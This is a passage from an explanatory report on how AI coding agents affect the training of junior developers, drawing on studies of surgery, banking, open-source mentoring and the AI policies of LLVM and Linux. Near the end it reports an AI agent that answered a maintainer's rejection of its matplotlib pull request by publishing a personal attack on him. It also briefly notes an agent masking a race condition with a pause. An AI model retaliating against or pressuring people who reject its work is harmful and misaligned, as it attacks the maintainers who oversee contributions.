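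The registry listed the sessions for October to December 2025. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues say they want to find out whether AI lets apprentices do more advanced work but leaves them understanding it less. One of them presented the project in March 2026, but as of early December neither the registry entry nor the project's own page gives results. With 800 apprentices, the trial could detect much smaller effects than the experiments with about 50 programmers. Its results will also be easier to apply to juniors than those of a trial with fractions. But the apprentices use a chatbot for about an hour and answer the questions straight away, so the results won't show how a year of working with an agent affects a junior's skill.

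## What happens to beginners' tasks and to the people who teach beginners?

Every novice in the experiments on skill had a task, but at work a beginner gets practice only if an employer has suitable tasks, and advice only if a colleague has time to teach. Agents can reduce both practice and advice. In surgery and banking, trainees learned less when new technology let experts do the important work without them. Some senior developers now use AI for work they once gave to juniors, though researchers disagree about how much of the fall in junior employment is due to AI. Open-source mentors who still teach newcomers say they spend more of their time checking whether newcomers understand what they have submitted.

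### Surgical trainees who mostly watched

In a traditional open operation, a surgeon usually needs an assistant, so a trainee has to take part. A surgical robot lets one surgeon do the whole operation from a console. The management researcher Matt Beane spent two years comparing how trainees learned the two kinds of surgery at five sites, and also interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), he found that trainees learned open surgery well by gradually doing more of it, much as Lave and Wenger would expect, but that the same approach failed with the robot.

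Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, illustrates the difference with a trainee called Kristen. In an open operation, she leads much of the work while the senior surgeon guides her. She then lets a more junior trainee put in the last stitches. Six months later, in a four-hour robotic operation, she is lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes. The surgeon knows she needs practice, but he does most of the work himself because she would be slower and make more mistakes. Beane said in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice" with robots.

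The practice trainees did get was also less useful. A surgeon could take back control in front of everyone by tapping a screen. One trainee, quoted on the medical website KevinMD (2018), compared this to being a child in the corner with a dunce cap, and said that in open surgery "you're still working".

A minority became competent anyway, and Beane thought it was at most one in five at the leading hospitals, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. These trainees specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed on simulators and watched operations on YouTube. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy required supervision. Some managed this by working in departments where the senior surgeons knew less about robots and noticed fewer of the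 trainees' mistakes.

Nobody punished them, but Beane linked these practices to over-specialised surgeons and a shortage of experts. Trainees who never learned robotic surgery properly were still allowed to perform it when they finished training.

The successful trainees gained their skill partly by avoiding the expert supervision that professional norms call for. A junior developer who can get interesting tasks only by taking them on quietly might also become skilled while learning to avoid review.

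Junior developers have some advantages over surgical trainees. They can practise on real open-source programs in the evening, and a company can give each of them an agent, whereas a patient needs only one surgeon at the console. But senior developers have the same reason as senior surgeons to leave juniors out. With an agent, a senior can often finish a task faster and with fewer mistakes than a junior would.

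### Bankers who passed the numbers on

Whether trainees lose out can also depend on how a team divides the work. Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, spent two years studying four groups in an investment bank that used software for financial analysis. In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the software, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Both juniors and seniors in these groups came to trust the software without understanding its calculations. In the other groups, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors commented on their reasoning. There, both juniors and seniors understood how the software's methods could affect an analysis.

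Keeping juniors away from the interpretation had saved the seniors time and reduced the risk of mistakes close to the client. Beane describes a group in which juniors and seniors ignored this arrangement and worked together. The work was slower, and the juniors made errors that were hard to catch. But they learned how to value a company from start to finish, and they discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

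Four groups is a small sample, and the seniors who shared the work of interpretation may just have been better teachers. Still, these bankers worked for the same employer and some understood their tools, so the software alone can't explain why others didn't. When Jonah forwards Piotr's comments to his agent and sends back the result, he is in much the same position as the juniors who only ran the software. He would be closer to the other group if Piotr asked him what he thought the agent had got wrong before telling him the answer. This would take longer, and Piotr would need a reason to do it.

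### What a beginner pays for training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that employers have a good reason not to teach skills people can use anywhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker away. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes the usual solution, which is for beginners to do useful work while they learn, so that the employer recovers the cost of training them before they leave. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts.

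In *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) calculated the version of this bargain that is most profitable for the employer. The beginner can't afford lessons and can't reliably promise to pay for them later, so the employer teaches him a certain amount for free, then teaches him the rest gradually in return for his work. In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), they added an AI system that does the beginner's simplest tasks.

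In a simplified version with invented numbers, a fully trained developer produces work worth $100,000 a year. Jonah earns nothing while he trains, and he will leave as soon as he could do better elsewhere with what he already knows. Everyone values money about 22% less for each year they have to wait for it.

To Jonah, earning $100,000 a year starting four years from now is worth the same as earning about $36,800 a year starting today. So the company can teach him enough at the start to produce $36,800 a year, and he will stay for a four-year training. If it taught him more, he would leave. It then teaches him just enough each year to keep him, until he knows everything. The company gains most from a four-year training, because with a longer one it would have to start him at a lower level, and with a shorter one it would get fewer years of work. The starting level is 1/*e* of a trained developer's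 output, where *e* is about 2.718.

Jonah's output grows at the same rate that the company discounts future output, so each year of his work is worth the same to the company when it decides. The company therefore gains his starting output multiplied by the number of years, or about $147,000.

Now suppose an agent can do, almost for free, whatever a beginner producing $60,000 a year could do. The company has no use for Jonah below that level, so it has to teach him up to it before he can pay for anything. It has less left to offer him after that, and he finishes sooner. The table gives several invented cases, in thousands of dollars:

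| Case | Trained developer, per year | Agent alone, per year | Ratio | Jonah's starting output | Length of training | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 100 | – | – | 37 | 4 years | 147 |
| Weak agent | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 37 | 4 years | 147 |
| Better agent | 100 | 60 | 1.7 | 60 | 2 years | 123 |
| Still better agent | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 80 | 0.9 years | 71 |
| Better agent that also helps experts | 170 | 60 | 2.8 | 63 | 4 years | 250 |

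If teaching Jonah costs $100,000 of Marit's time in every case, the company loses money on him only in the fourth.

The ratio in the table, which Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, is what a trained person produces with AI divided by what AI produces alone. They proved that when it is above *e*, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below *e* this is not guaranteed, although training may still be profitable for a while, as in the third case. If agents keep getting better at beginners' work without making experts more productive, the gain from training shrinks towards nothing. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the two effects of AI.

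The model leaves out some things that matter in software. Jonah can learn from courses or from the agent, so the company doesn't control how fast he learns. Seniors also teach for reasons other than profit, as the engineers in the proximity study did. The model covers knowledge that an expert can hand over on purpose, but people often pick up norms just by being around others. If Jonah's training shrinks from four years to two, he may end up just as skilled but have had half as much time to watch how Marit deals with people.

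Even if companies kept hiring as many juniors as before, those juniors could learn less. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices acquire the skill of the expert they work with. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts may need fewer novices. The remaining novices then work with less skilled experts, and later have less to teach novices of their own. But automation could also free up so much of the best experts' time that they take on more projects and more novices. There are anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but no data yet on where displaced juniors end up.

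### Juniors' tasks in six Korean companies

Coding agents may threaten this bargain more than chatbots do. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) distinguishes AI that only helps people from AI that can work by itself. With the first kind, people do the work and ask the AI for help with harder problems, which benefits novices most, as in the customer-support study. The second kind can replace people who do routine work.

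Yu and Moon heard about such replacement when they interviewed six senior engineers in March 2026. One, a startup founder, had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" he asked, adding that he didn't think there was anything. Other seniors said that AI now handled much of the routine coding, first attempts at debugging and documentation.

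The founder had begun his own career with this kind of work, as a part-time developer who wrote code to order, debugged it and tested whatever came back. He also said that finding the next generation of seniors was a serious problem that nobody had solved. His decision still made financial sense for his company, because if he trained juniors, he would bear the whole cost and another company might then hire them.

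A senior engineer at a large electronics company said that he could now do most of what juniors used to do, but that the juniors there still did much the same work and learned much the same things, with AI added. None of the other five seniors reported this. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that formal training programmes at large companies protect juniors' tasks from managers' calculations about efficiency. That is plausible, but a large company may also just have more money than a startup, and this contrast is based mainly on two people.

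The same engineer recalled that early in his career he did minor jobs carefully and without complaint, and taught himself more on the side, until his seniors began to trust him and gave him harder work. The dull tasks let him show that he was reliable as well as giving him practice, as small fixes did for Fred. A junior who no longer gets such tasks needs another way to show reliability.

The eight students and recent graduates could not easily make up for the loss at university. One had wanted to do assignments alone and learn from his mistakes, but gave up when everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect marks. One of the seniors said he would give a lot of credit to an applicant who had worked directly with real data, but he also said juniors were getting fewer chances to do routine work. Yu and Moon recruited everyone through their own contacts, so the interviews can't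 show how common any of this is.

### Is AI the reason for the missing jobs?

Employment figures show young people falling behind in occupations where AI can do much of the work, including programming. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

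AI's contribution to this gap is disputed. As Yu and Moon point out, earlier work by the same three researchers found that entry-level jobs exposed to AI had begun to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and central banks were raising interest rates. Because the decline began before most employers had AI, AI can't have started it, but may have prolonged or deepened it. Garicano, who thinks AI is partly responsible, called the early hiring figures only the weakest kind of correlation.

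Comparing companies gives somewhat better evidence. Garicano's slides summarise a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum based on American résumés and job advertisements. Junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI, mainly because those companies hired more slowly, while promotions of existing staff rose. A general downturn would not obviously produce this combination, but companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

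If this pattern holds in software, juniors who already have a job may be doing well, and might even get more attention from seniors because there are fewer juniors. People who never get hired would lose the most, because they would miss both the practice and the chance to learn from colleagues how a team works.

### Mentors in Google Summer of Code

Some experts teach beginners without needing their labour. Google Summer of Code, an online programme, pays newcomers to work on open-source projects with volunteer mentors. More than 1,000 organisations have taken part since 2005. Applicants find a project, sometimes make a small contribution to it, and write a proposal. The mentors choose whom to accept, guide them, review their code, and decide halfway through and at the end whether they pass. Some newcomers later return as mentors.

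In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how generative AI has affected this arrangement. They screened every discussion on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to March 2026. They found 15 relevant discussions, all from March 2025 or later, with 194 replies and involving mentors from 25 organisations.

In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. They chose them from 132 questionnaire respondents to get a range of roles, experience, organisation sizes and opinions of AI. Five felt positive about AI tools in open-source development, four felt negative and six were neutral. Three of the researchers work at Google, which runs the programme. The researchers interviewed no newcomers, so their findings about what newcomers do and learn are mentors' impressions.

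Mentors said they could no longer judge applicants by their work. One received proposals that still contained the AI model's reply, "here is the proposal you asked for". Another accepted someone whose proposal looked correct, then found that this person couldn't run basic commands or use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Mentors also couldn't tell applicants apart by small starter tasks any more, so one organisation had to meet applicants in person more often.

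The same uncertainty continued after newcomers started. A mentor recalled that reviews used to go better because he understood what the author was thinking, and said he now had to be more guarded. Another wanted to know the reason for a change, and the contributors replied with text that an AI model had written. Mentors relied more on a person's record. One said that if applicants had already contributed to the project, he knew they were capable even if AI had written their application. This makes sense for the mentor, but it doesn't help newcomers who have no record yet.

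### From teaching to checking

Checking took time that mentors would rather have spent on teaching. They had more code to review, and they had to review it more carefully because they could not assume that contributors had read their own code. One mentor described pull requests of 5,000 lines from contributors who expected a complete review within two days. Mentors also had to enforce rules about AI, which differed between organisations. One mentor saw a discussion every other week about whether to fail a contributor for breaking the rules.

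Some of the lost teaching had passed on norms and skills together. One mentor described debugging with a contributor as "serious mental effort" that had helped both of them grow. By contrast, a contributor working with another mentor said they couldn't open more pull requests until their AI allowance renewed.

One organisation with fewer than ten regular contributors left the programme because the extra demands were too much. Its mentor said, "It is just not in our bandwidth." Other mentors talked about fatigue and drain, and some worried that newcomers were learning too little to stay. If mentors give up as well, the programme loses them and the future mentors they would have taught.

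The interviews can't show how widespread this is. Xing and colleagues did not measure mentors' hours, and people who remember earlier summers fondly may underestimate how much checking they did then. People with complaints are also more likely to write to a mailing list. But the complaints did not come only from people who dislike AI, since the mentor who described the AI-generated response and the 5,000-line pull requests was among the three who felt most positive about it.

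Mentors also reported benefits. AI reviewers gave contributors immediate feedback, although one mentor found that they caught syntax errors but missed logic errors. One mentor used AI to prepare introductory material and answer newcomers' questions faster. Another built a dashboard of unanswered reports. A third relied on automatic meeting transcripts and pull request summaries, and said he would have struggled to find time to mentor without them. Even a mentor who strongly disliked AI tools in open source used GitHub Copilot to review larger changes, because it was "much better than us at catching" security problems and subtle bugs.

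These tools save time on coordination and routine checks, which could in principle leave mentors more time to teach. The tools didn't help mentors judge what a newcomer had understood. They can also put newcomers off. One mentor had seen people drop out after getting automated or generic replies.

### Rules that mentors can check

The organisations' rules ranged from a complete ban on AI to judging code only by its quality. Contributors were responsible for what they submitted under every approach, but some approaches were much harder to enforce than others.

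To enforce a rule about authorship, such as "do not submit code written by AI", a mentor has to find out whether AI wrote the code. The mentor whose organisation left the programme had a strict ban, and said it was "next to impossible" to attribute code to AI with confidence. Emoji, outdated components or a very long pull request could make mentors suspicious, but a person might produce any of these. A mentor who relies on such signs will sometimes accuse newcomers who followed the rule and miss others who hid their use of AI.

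Requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI reduces the guesswork, but it depends on their honesty and creates more work. When contributors disclosed it, one mentor ran extra tests and estimated that the review took 20–30% longer. A newcomer might reasonably conclude that honesty leads to closer scrutiny, though the extra tests may be justified.

A rule about understanding requires contributors to be able to explain and defend what they submit. Mentors can check this without knowing where the code came from. When code looked AI-assisted, one mentor asked why the contributor had chosen that approach and how they had tested it, without accusing them of anything. A contributor who could not answer had not met the rule, and the mentor could correct a partly wrong answer on the spot. In the same conversation, the mentor could check the rule, teach the newcomer something and give them practice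 at answering for code.

Contributors can have an AI model answer written questions, so some mentors watched applicants work. One asked them to share their screens and write code during an interview. This takes a lot of a volunteer's time, and a nervous beginner may perform badly in front of a stranger despite understanding the code. A rule that newcomers must understand the code they submit still lets them have AI write everything they can explain, so it doesn't ensure they practise writing code themselves.

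Xing and colleagues used these accounts to propose a framework of five positions on AI, from prohibition to routine use. To use it, each organisation decides what newcomers should learn and how much checking its mentors can manage. No one has yet tried the framework over a full summer.

Newcomers can also learn from how mentors respond to a broken rule. One organisation that banned AI still accepted applicants who rewrote their proposals after it confronted them about using it. Those applicants could see that admitting a mistake and correcting it would not end their chances.

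## What can tools, employers and open-source projects do about it?

Toolmakers can build assistants that give hints instead of solutions, employers can give senior developers time to teach, and open-source projects can decide which work newcomers must do themselves. There is little evidence on how well any of this works. The best evidence comes from a school experiment in mathematics rather than programming, in which hints avoided the harm caused by ready-made solutions. Two detailed proposals for employers include no trial. Open-source projects wrote their rules largely to protect reviewers' time, and what newcomers learn from them mostly has to be inferred.

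### Assistants that hold back the answer

If Jonah asks an ordinary assistant why the calendar never offers the 31st, it will probably correct the loop. An assistant designed for teaching might instead ask him which day the loop reaches last. *Learning, Not Just Coding* (Sapoglu and Mohamed, 2026) describes one called VibeLearner, which runs inside a widely used code editor and has three modes. Socratic mode asks guiding questions and withholds the solution. Hinted mode gives limited practical guidance, and Show-and-Tell mode explains the idea step by step with small examples. The chosen mode applies to the whole conversation.

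The evaluation compared VibeLearner with an ordinary assistant running on the same language model, so any difference came from the instructions. It used five common beginners' mistakes and two invented users, one who demanded fixes and one who asked about concepts. When the first user wanted a crashing loop fixed, the ordinary assistant supplied working code, while VibeLearner asked the user to trace the loop by hand. One teaching expert judged the replies, and no students took part. The comparison shows that instructions can make a model withhold working code, but not that anyone learns more as a result.

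Companies that sell AI models have added similar features. In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode that guides users with questions, and Anthropic gave its agent Claude Code a learning style that leaves small pieces of code for the user to write.

The strongest evidence for this kind of design is still the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which practice with an ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores while a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss. This is a good reason to prefer hints to solutions, but a weaker reason to prefer hints to no AI, since the hints avoided a loss on the exam without producing a gain. The researchers also chose which chatbot each student used, whereas Jonah could open a different assistant in another window.

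He would have several reasons to do so. Sapoglu and Mohamed expect people who are used to instant code to find such an assistant slow or restrictive. At work, a junior loses time today and benefits months later, if at all, while the manager sees only how many tasks are finished. Even a junior who knows he is learning less may make the same choice. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students could mostly tell how well they understood their programs, and many still preferred the agent that left them understanding less.

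Switching the mode off is sometimes sensible. A question about loop counters doesn't help someone who doesn't know what a loop counter is, and Sapoglu and Mohamed acknowledge that inexperienced learners may need more explicit guidance first. They suggest explaining to users why the assistant is holding back, letting them adjust the level of help, and letting teachers decide when the limits apply. An employer could likewise require hints for some of a junior's tasks, but it would have to allow more time for those tasks so that juniors aren't penalized for working more slowly.

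### Practising on a team of agents

Another approach is to let novices practise directing and checking agents before real work depends on it. *AgentForge* (Fang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a platform that divides bug repair into four jobs. A planner identifies the likely cause and says what would count as a fix, and an author makes the change. A reviewer approves it or sends it back, and a tester decides whether the evidence is good enough. The novice does one job while agents do the other three, then moves on to another job with a new bug.

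Thirty-seven students on an advanced software engineering course tried it during a class. Everyone who attempted the planning and authoring jobs completed them, but 29 of 31 completed testing and only 29 of 36 completed reviewing. Reviewing also took longest, at about seven minutes versus three or four for the others. However, every student got the same bug for a given job, and the reviewing bug was one of the two harder ones, so reviewing itself may not have caused the difficulty.

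Afterwards the students rated their understanding of how a repair proceeds at 4.3 out of 5, up from 3.8, and their readiness to take part in one at 4.0, up from 3.4. There was no comparison group, and people often say they understand something better just after a class on it. The students took a knowledge test only at the end, so their scores can't show improvement. They answered 83% of the questions correctly on average, but only 20% of the students could interpret test evidence correctly. They were also less sure whether to approve a fix whose only faults were stylistic. That depends partly on a team's norms, so Jonah would have to find out what Piotr's team does.

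The platform had a coach that would draft a response on request. Students submitted 130 responses after asking for a draft, and 85% of these were exact copies of it. Unedited drafts scored an average of 95 out of 100 for quality, compared with 58 for responses that students wrote without the coach. A teacher who looked only at those scores would have ranked the copying students highest, although they did not do significantly better on the knowledge test. Fang and colleagues conclude that such support should fade as learners gain experience. They also suggest giving novices deliberately incomplete work from agents, so that they practise finding what is missing.

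### Seniors who are paid to teach

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman propose making people responsible for how juniors develop. A software mode can't take on that responsibility or introduce a junior to anyone. They argue that agents speed up senior developers but slow down juniors, who lack the judgment to direct and check the agents' work. This gives companies a reason to hire only seniors, and eventually the profession runs out of seniors to hire.

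Under one proposal, companies would keep hiring juniors, accept that juniors will at first reduce what a team can produce, and make their development an explicit goal. Juniors would work with a preceptor, a role borrowed from nursing, where an experienced nurse supervises a beginner during real work. Selected seniors would train for the role, and each would guide three to five juniors on a product team for at least a year. The juniors would join in prompting, debugging and reviewing, and the preceptor would explain judgments that usually go unspoken. The juniors' coding assistants would ask them questions before writing code and keep track of their weaknesses, and preceptors could read the chat logs.

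If Marit had been Jonah's preceptor, she could have let him use an agent on the calendar but first asked him what else in the company might depend on the missing day. He might then have found the sales report before it went wrong. He would also have heard how she directs an agent, which he otherwise misses because she does it in private sessions. This would have given him most of what newcomers need according to the theory of apprenticeship, including correction from someone whose opinion matters to them.

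The proposal would also be expensive. Russinovich and Hanselman say that companies commonly have about ten juniors for each technical lead. At that ratio, a company with 30 juniors needs three leads, but the proposal would require six to ten preceptors. They also assume an almost unlimited budget for running AI models. They don't report a trial, and the ratio and the programme's length are their own estimates.

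The proximity study gives some indirect support, since engineers who got more feedback from nearby teammates seemed to write better code later. It also confirms the drawback for experienced engineers, who wrote less code themselves. Becker's argument about training predicts that a rival could then hire the people a company had paid to train. Russinovich and Hanselman appeal to companies' long-term interest in having senior engineers, but each company would prefer its competitors to train them.

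Employers would also need a way to tell good preceptors from bad ones. Counting their meetings or the chat logs they read would encourage superficial effort. For the same reason, the retailer in the proximity study did not reward detailed review comments. Having a preceptor's juniors explain a recent change to another team would be a harder test to fake.

### Reviewing prompts along with code

Feng and colleagues suggest a smaller change, which they call prompt and code reviews. A junior would submit the code with a statement of the problem and the expected result, the main prompts that led to the solution, and a short explanation, written by the junior, of why they chose that approach. Jonah would have to write for himself that the loop stopped a day early. Piotr could see whether Jonah had asked for a test or the agent had added one unprompted.

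The suggestion came out of interviews and exercises, and the study did not test it. The closest it came was its last phase, in which seniors read juniors' prompts. The seniors found signs of over-reliance and places where juniors had accepted wrong suggestions, so prompts can give a mentor something to work with. But nobody followed the juniors to see whether comments on their prompts changed how they worked. One senior's company already collects useful prompts in a shared document, which lets people learn from good examples without anyone examining their mistakes.

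Prompt reviews would add to a job that many reviewers already find too big. One senior warned that the amount of code AI produces exhausts reviewers, and that they let things through. Feng and colleagues therefore propose that juniors pick only two or three important prompts. This saves time and spares juniors from showing every false start, but they may leave out what a mentor needs to see, such as five requests in a row for another fix. An agent could also write the explanation that the junior was supposed to write.

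Juniors would lose some privacy too. Many developers find AI easier to ask because they can do it without fear of embarrassment, and that advantage disappears if a senior will read the question later. Jonah might stop asking basic questions, or ask them from his own phone. This is a bigger problem for the preceptor proposal, in which seniors can read juniors' logs, than for prompt reviews in which juniors choose what to show. A company could reduce the problem by keeping the logs out of performance reviews, but only if juniors trusted it to do so.

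### What LLVM asks of contributors

LLVM is an open-source project that makes components for compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. It adopted a policy on AI after nuisance contributions rose during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has taken a different approach. Its main rules are in *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel documentation written for developers and the AI tools they use.

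| | LLVM | Linux kernel, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a change | The contributor, who is always its author | The person who submits it |
| Disclosure | Label substantial AI-generated content | No compulsory AI tag, but maintainers still want to know how a change was made |
| Agents acting alone | Forbidden without human approval | An assistant must never send anything itself |
| AI reviewers | Allowed only if a person checks the comments before they appear | In use on submitted changes |
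| Beginners' tasks | Closed to AI | No such rule on the page about AI assistants |

LLVM's policy allows contributors to use any tool, but they must read everything it generates before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about the work during review. Under the policy's "golden rule", a change must be worth more to the project than the time reviewers spend on it. Jonah could tell from Marit's face how much an interruption disrupted her. A newcomer who works mainly with an agent has few such signals, and without the rule might never notice how much of reviewers' time a change takes.

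The policy describes almost exactly what Jonah did with Piotr's comments. According to LLVM, passing feedback to a language model "doesn't help anyone grow", and new contributors should instead start with small changes that they fully understand. The policy also strongly recommends that people write their own pull request descriptions, including anything they are still unsure about. A newcomer who followed this advice would practise explaining a change and admitting doubt before a reviewer asked.

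The labels are there to help reviewers, and LLVM says it doesn't use them to track which code came from AI. Newcomers could learn from the labels that they don't need to hide their use of AI, but that depends on how reviewers treat labelled work. A newcomer who waits longer for a review because of a label may leave it off next time.

LLVM's strictest rule bans using AI to fix issues marked "good first issue". The project explains that these tasks are rarely urgent and exist so that new contributors can get to know the code. The rule therefore does little harm, since a minor fault just stays in the program for longer. It is harder to enforce, because it depends on who wrote the code, which mentors in Google Summer of Code found almost impossible to check. The rule gives honest newcomers useful practice, but others can easily break it to look capable.

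Unlike most agent instruction files, the policy gives reasons for its rules, but people who break them may get less explanation. Maintainers paste in a standard reply saying that the change seems to violate the policy and "requires additional justification". This saves reviewers from writing a fresh explanation for work that nobody read, but it gives only a link to a beginner who made an honest mistake and may need a conversation. LLVM does ask its maintainers to spend time helping new contributors, so the discussion can continue after the standard reply.

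### Linux drops its AI tag

The Linux kernel project tried compulsory disclosure and dropped it within a year. At first, its documentation required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and its model version. A later version of the page required only the word "LLM", and by early November 2026 the project had removed the section.

In October the developer Sasha Levin argued that the tag did not work. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), only about 10% of 18,533 changes for the next version carried it, although developers were thought to use AI much more widely. Many contributors had not heard of the requirement, and others ignored it. The senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman had asked colleagues on the Linux kernel mailing list in July to keep the tag because it was already useful to him, but by October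 he supported removing it.

A newcomer reading the kernel's recent changes could not tell whether an untagged change was written by hand or with AI by someone who ignored the tagging rule. When many people ignore a rule, newcomers learn that it is optional, and removing the rule prevents this. But removing it also takes away one way for newcomers to find out that experienced developers use AI, which matters if developers otherwise hide it.

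The Linux kernel project still asks contributors to disclose some tool use. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks them to mention any tool that found the problem they are fixing, partly so that other developers hear about useful tools. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a change was made, but they want this in the cover letter (the message that introduces the change), not in the permanent record. LPAR, a critic of the decision, objects that it will be hard to tell later whether AI caused a defect. That would also make it harder for the project to learn from its mistakes.

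The rules on responsibility did not change. Every change to the kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit it. AI agents may not add this line, and the person who signs must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. For newcomers, this makes accountability concrete, because they put their own name to each change. But they can still sign without reading the code, just as Jonah can approve a pull request without opening it.

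The instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs might teach more. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to reproduce the fault, then write a fix and test it. It must say which of these steps it could not do, because maintainers waste time on unverified reports. It then leaves the result for a person to review. A newcomer who watched an agent follow this procedure would see how to write a careful bug report that is honest about its gaps.

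Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, opposes any rule that forbids particular tools. Linuxiac reports that he wants developers to understand what they are doing whatever tools they use, and that he sarcastically suggested banning compilers so that people could prove they understood their programs. The project also uses AI to review code. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a bot that checks submitted changes with several advanced models, which are meant to catch each other's fabrications. The bot could relieve overworked reviewers, one of whom stopped reviewing the kernel's memory management code because of poor AI submissions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. It could also mean that newcomers hear from fewer human reviewers.

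### An agent takes a beginner's task

In February 2026, an agent using the account crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library (Willison, 2026). The pull request addressed a "Good first issue" about a small possible gain in speed. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the issue was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

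Shambaugh reproduces the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by a machine that could do his work, and called his motive "insecurity, plain and simple". The agent also complained that he had not rejected the pull request for bad code. That was true, but the quality of the code was irrelevant because the project had left the task open so that a beginner could learn from it.

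Shambaugh did not know at first whether he was dealing with an agent or a person. In an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said that the account had been active for 59 hours without a break and that the attack took up only an hour or two of that time. He said someone could have steered the agent for part of the 59 hours, but not for all of them.

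One incident can't show how often agents behave like this, and most newcomers will never see anything similar from theirs. But the post was a worse example of how to take rejection than anything David did on the Python list, since he just left. The incident also shows why LLVM bans agents that act without human approval. If a person has to approve each comment, somebody has read it first and can be asked to apologise for it. Without such a rule, the maintainer has to work out who is responsible while dealing with the attack.

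### Is the old practice still worth protecting?

Reserving small bugs for beginners may train them for work that is disappearing. Fixing simple faults by hand could become like the outdated cuts that the butchers' apprentices practised at trade school. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that he was talking about a recent version of the kernel, and that one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. His joke about compilers is relevant here too, because few programmers now write the processor's instructions themselves and nobody thinks less of them for it.

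The usual reply is that checking an agent's work takes the same judgment as doing it. Russinovich and Hanselman describe a program that crashed because of a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. An agent added a short pause. This can make the crash rarer without removing its cause, so a junior who saw the tests pass might have accepted the fix. When a developer challenged the agent, it responded that its reasoning was wrong. But agents can also abandon correct reasoning when challenged, so the response is useful only to someone who already understands the problem.

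The comparison between coding agents and compilers is imperfect. A compiler translates precise instructions reliably enough that programmers rarely check its output. But a request such as "let passengers cancel a booking" leaves many decisions to the agent, and somebody has to check what it decided.

Still, the reply shows only that juniors need judgment, not that they must get it by fixing small bugs alone. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who had worked without AI were later better at finding faults, which favours the old practice. Novices might learn as much by looking for planted mistakes in an agent's work, as Fang and colleagues propose, but that needs testing. The reply will also weaken if AI reviewers improve enough that people seldom find anything the AI missed.

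Even then, small tasks would have a use that doesn't depend on skill. According to LLVM's policy, before language models, maintainers would often review any change, because sending one suggested that the contributor might stay. Agents have made that sign much less reliable. Reserving a task for people gives a newcomer a way to show interest and a maintainer a reason to spend an hour on that newcomer, even though an agent could have written the code in minutes.
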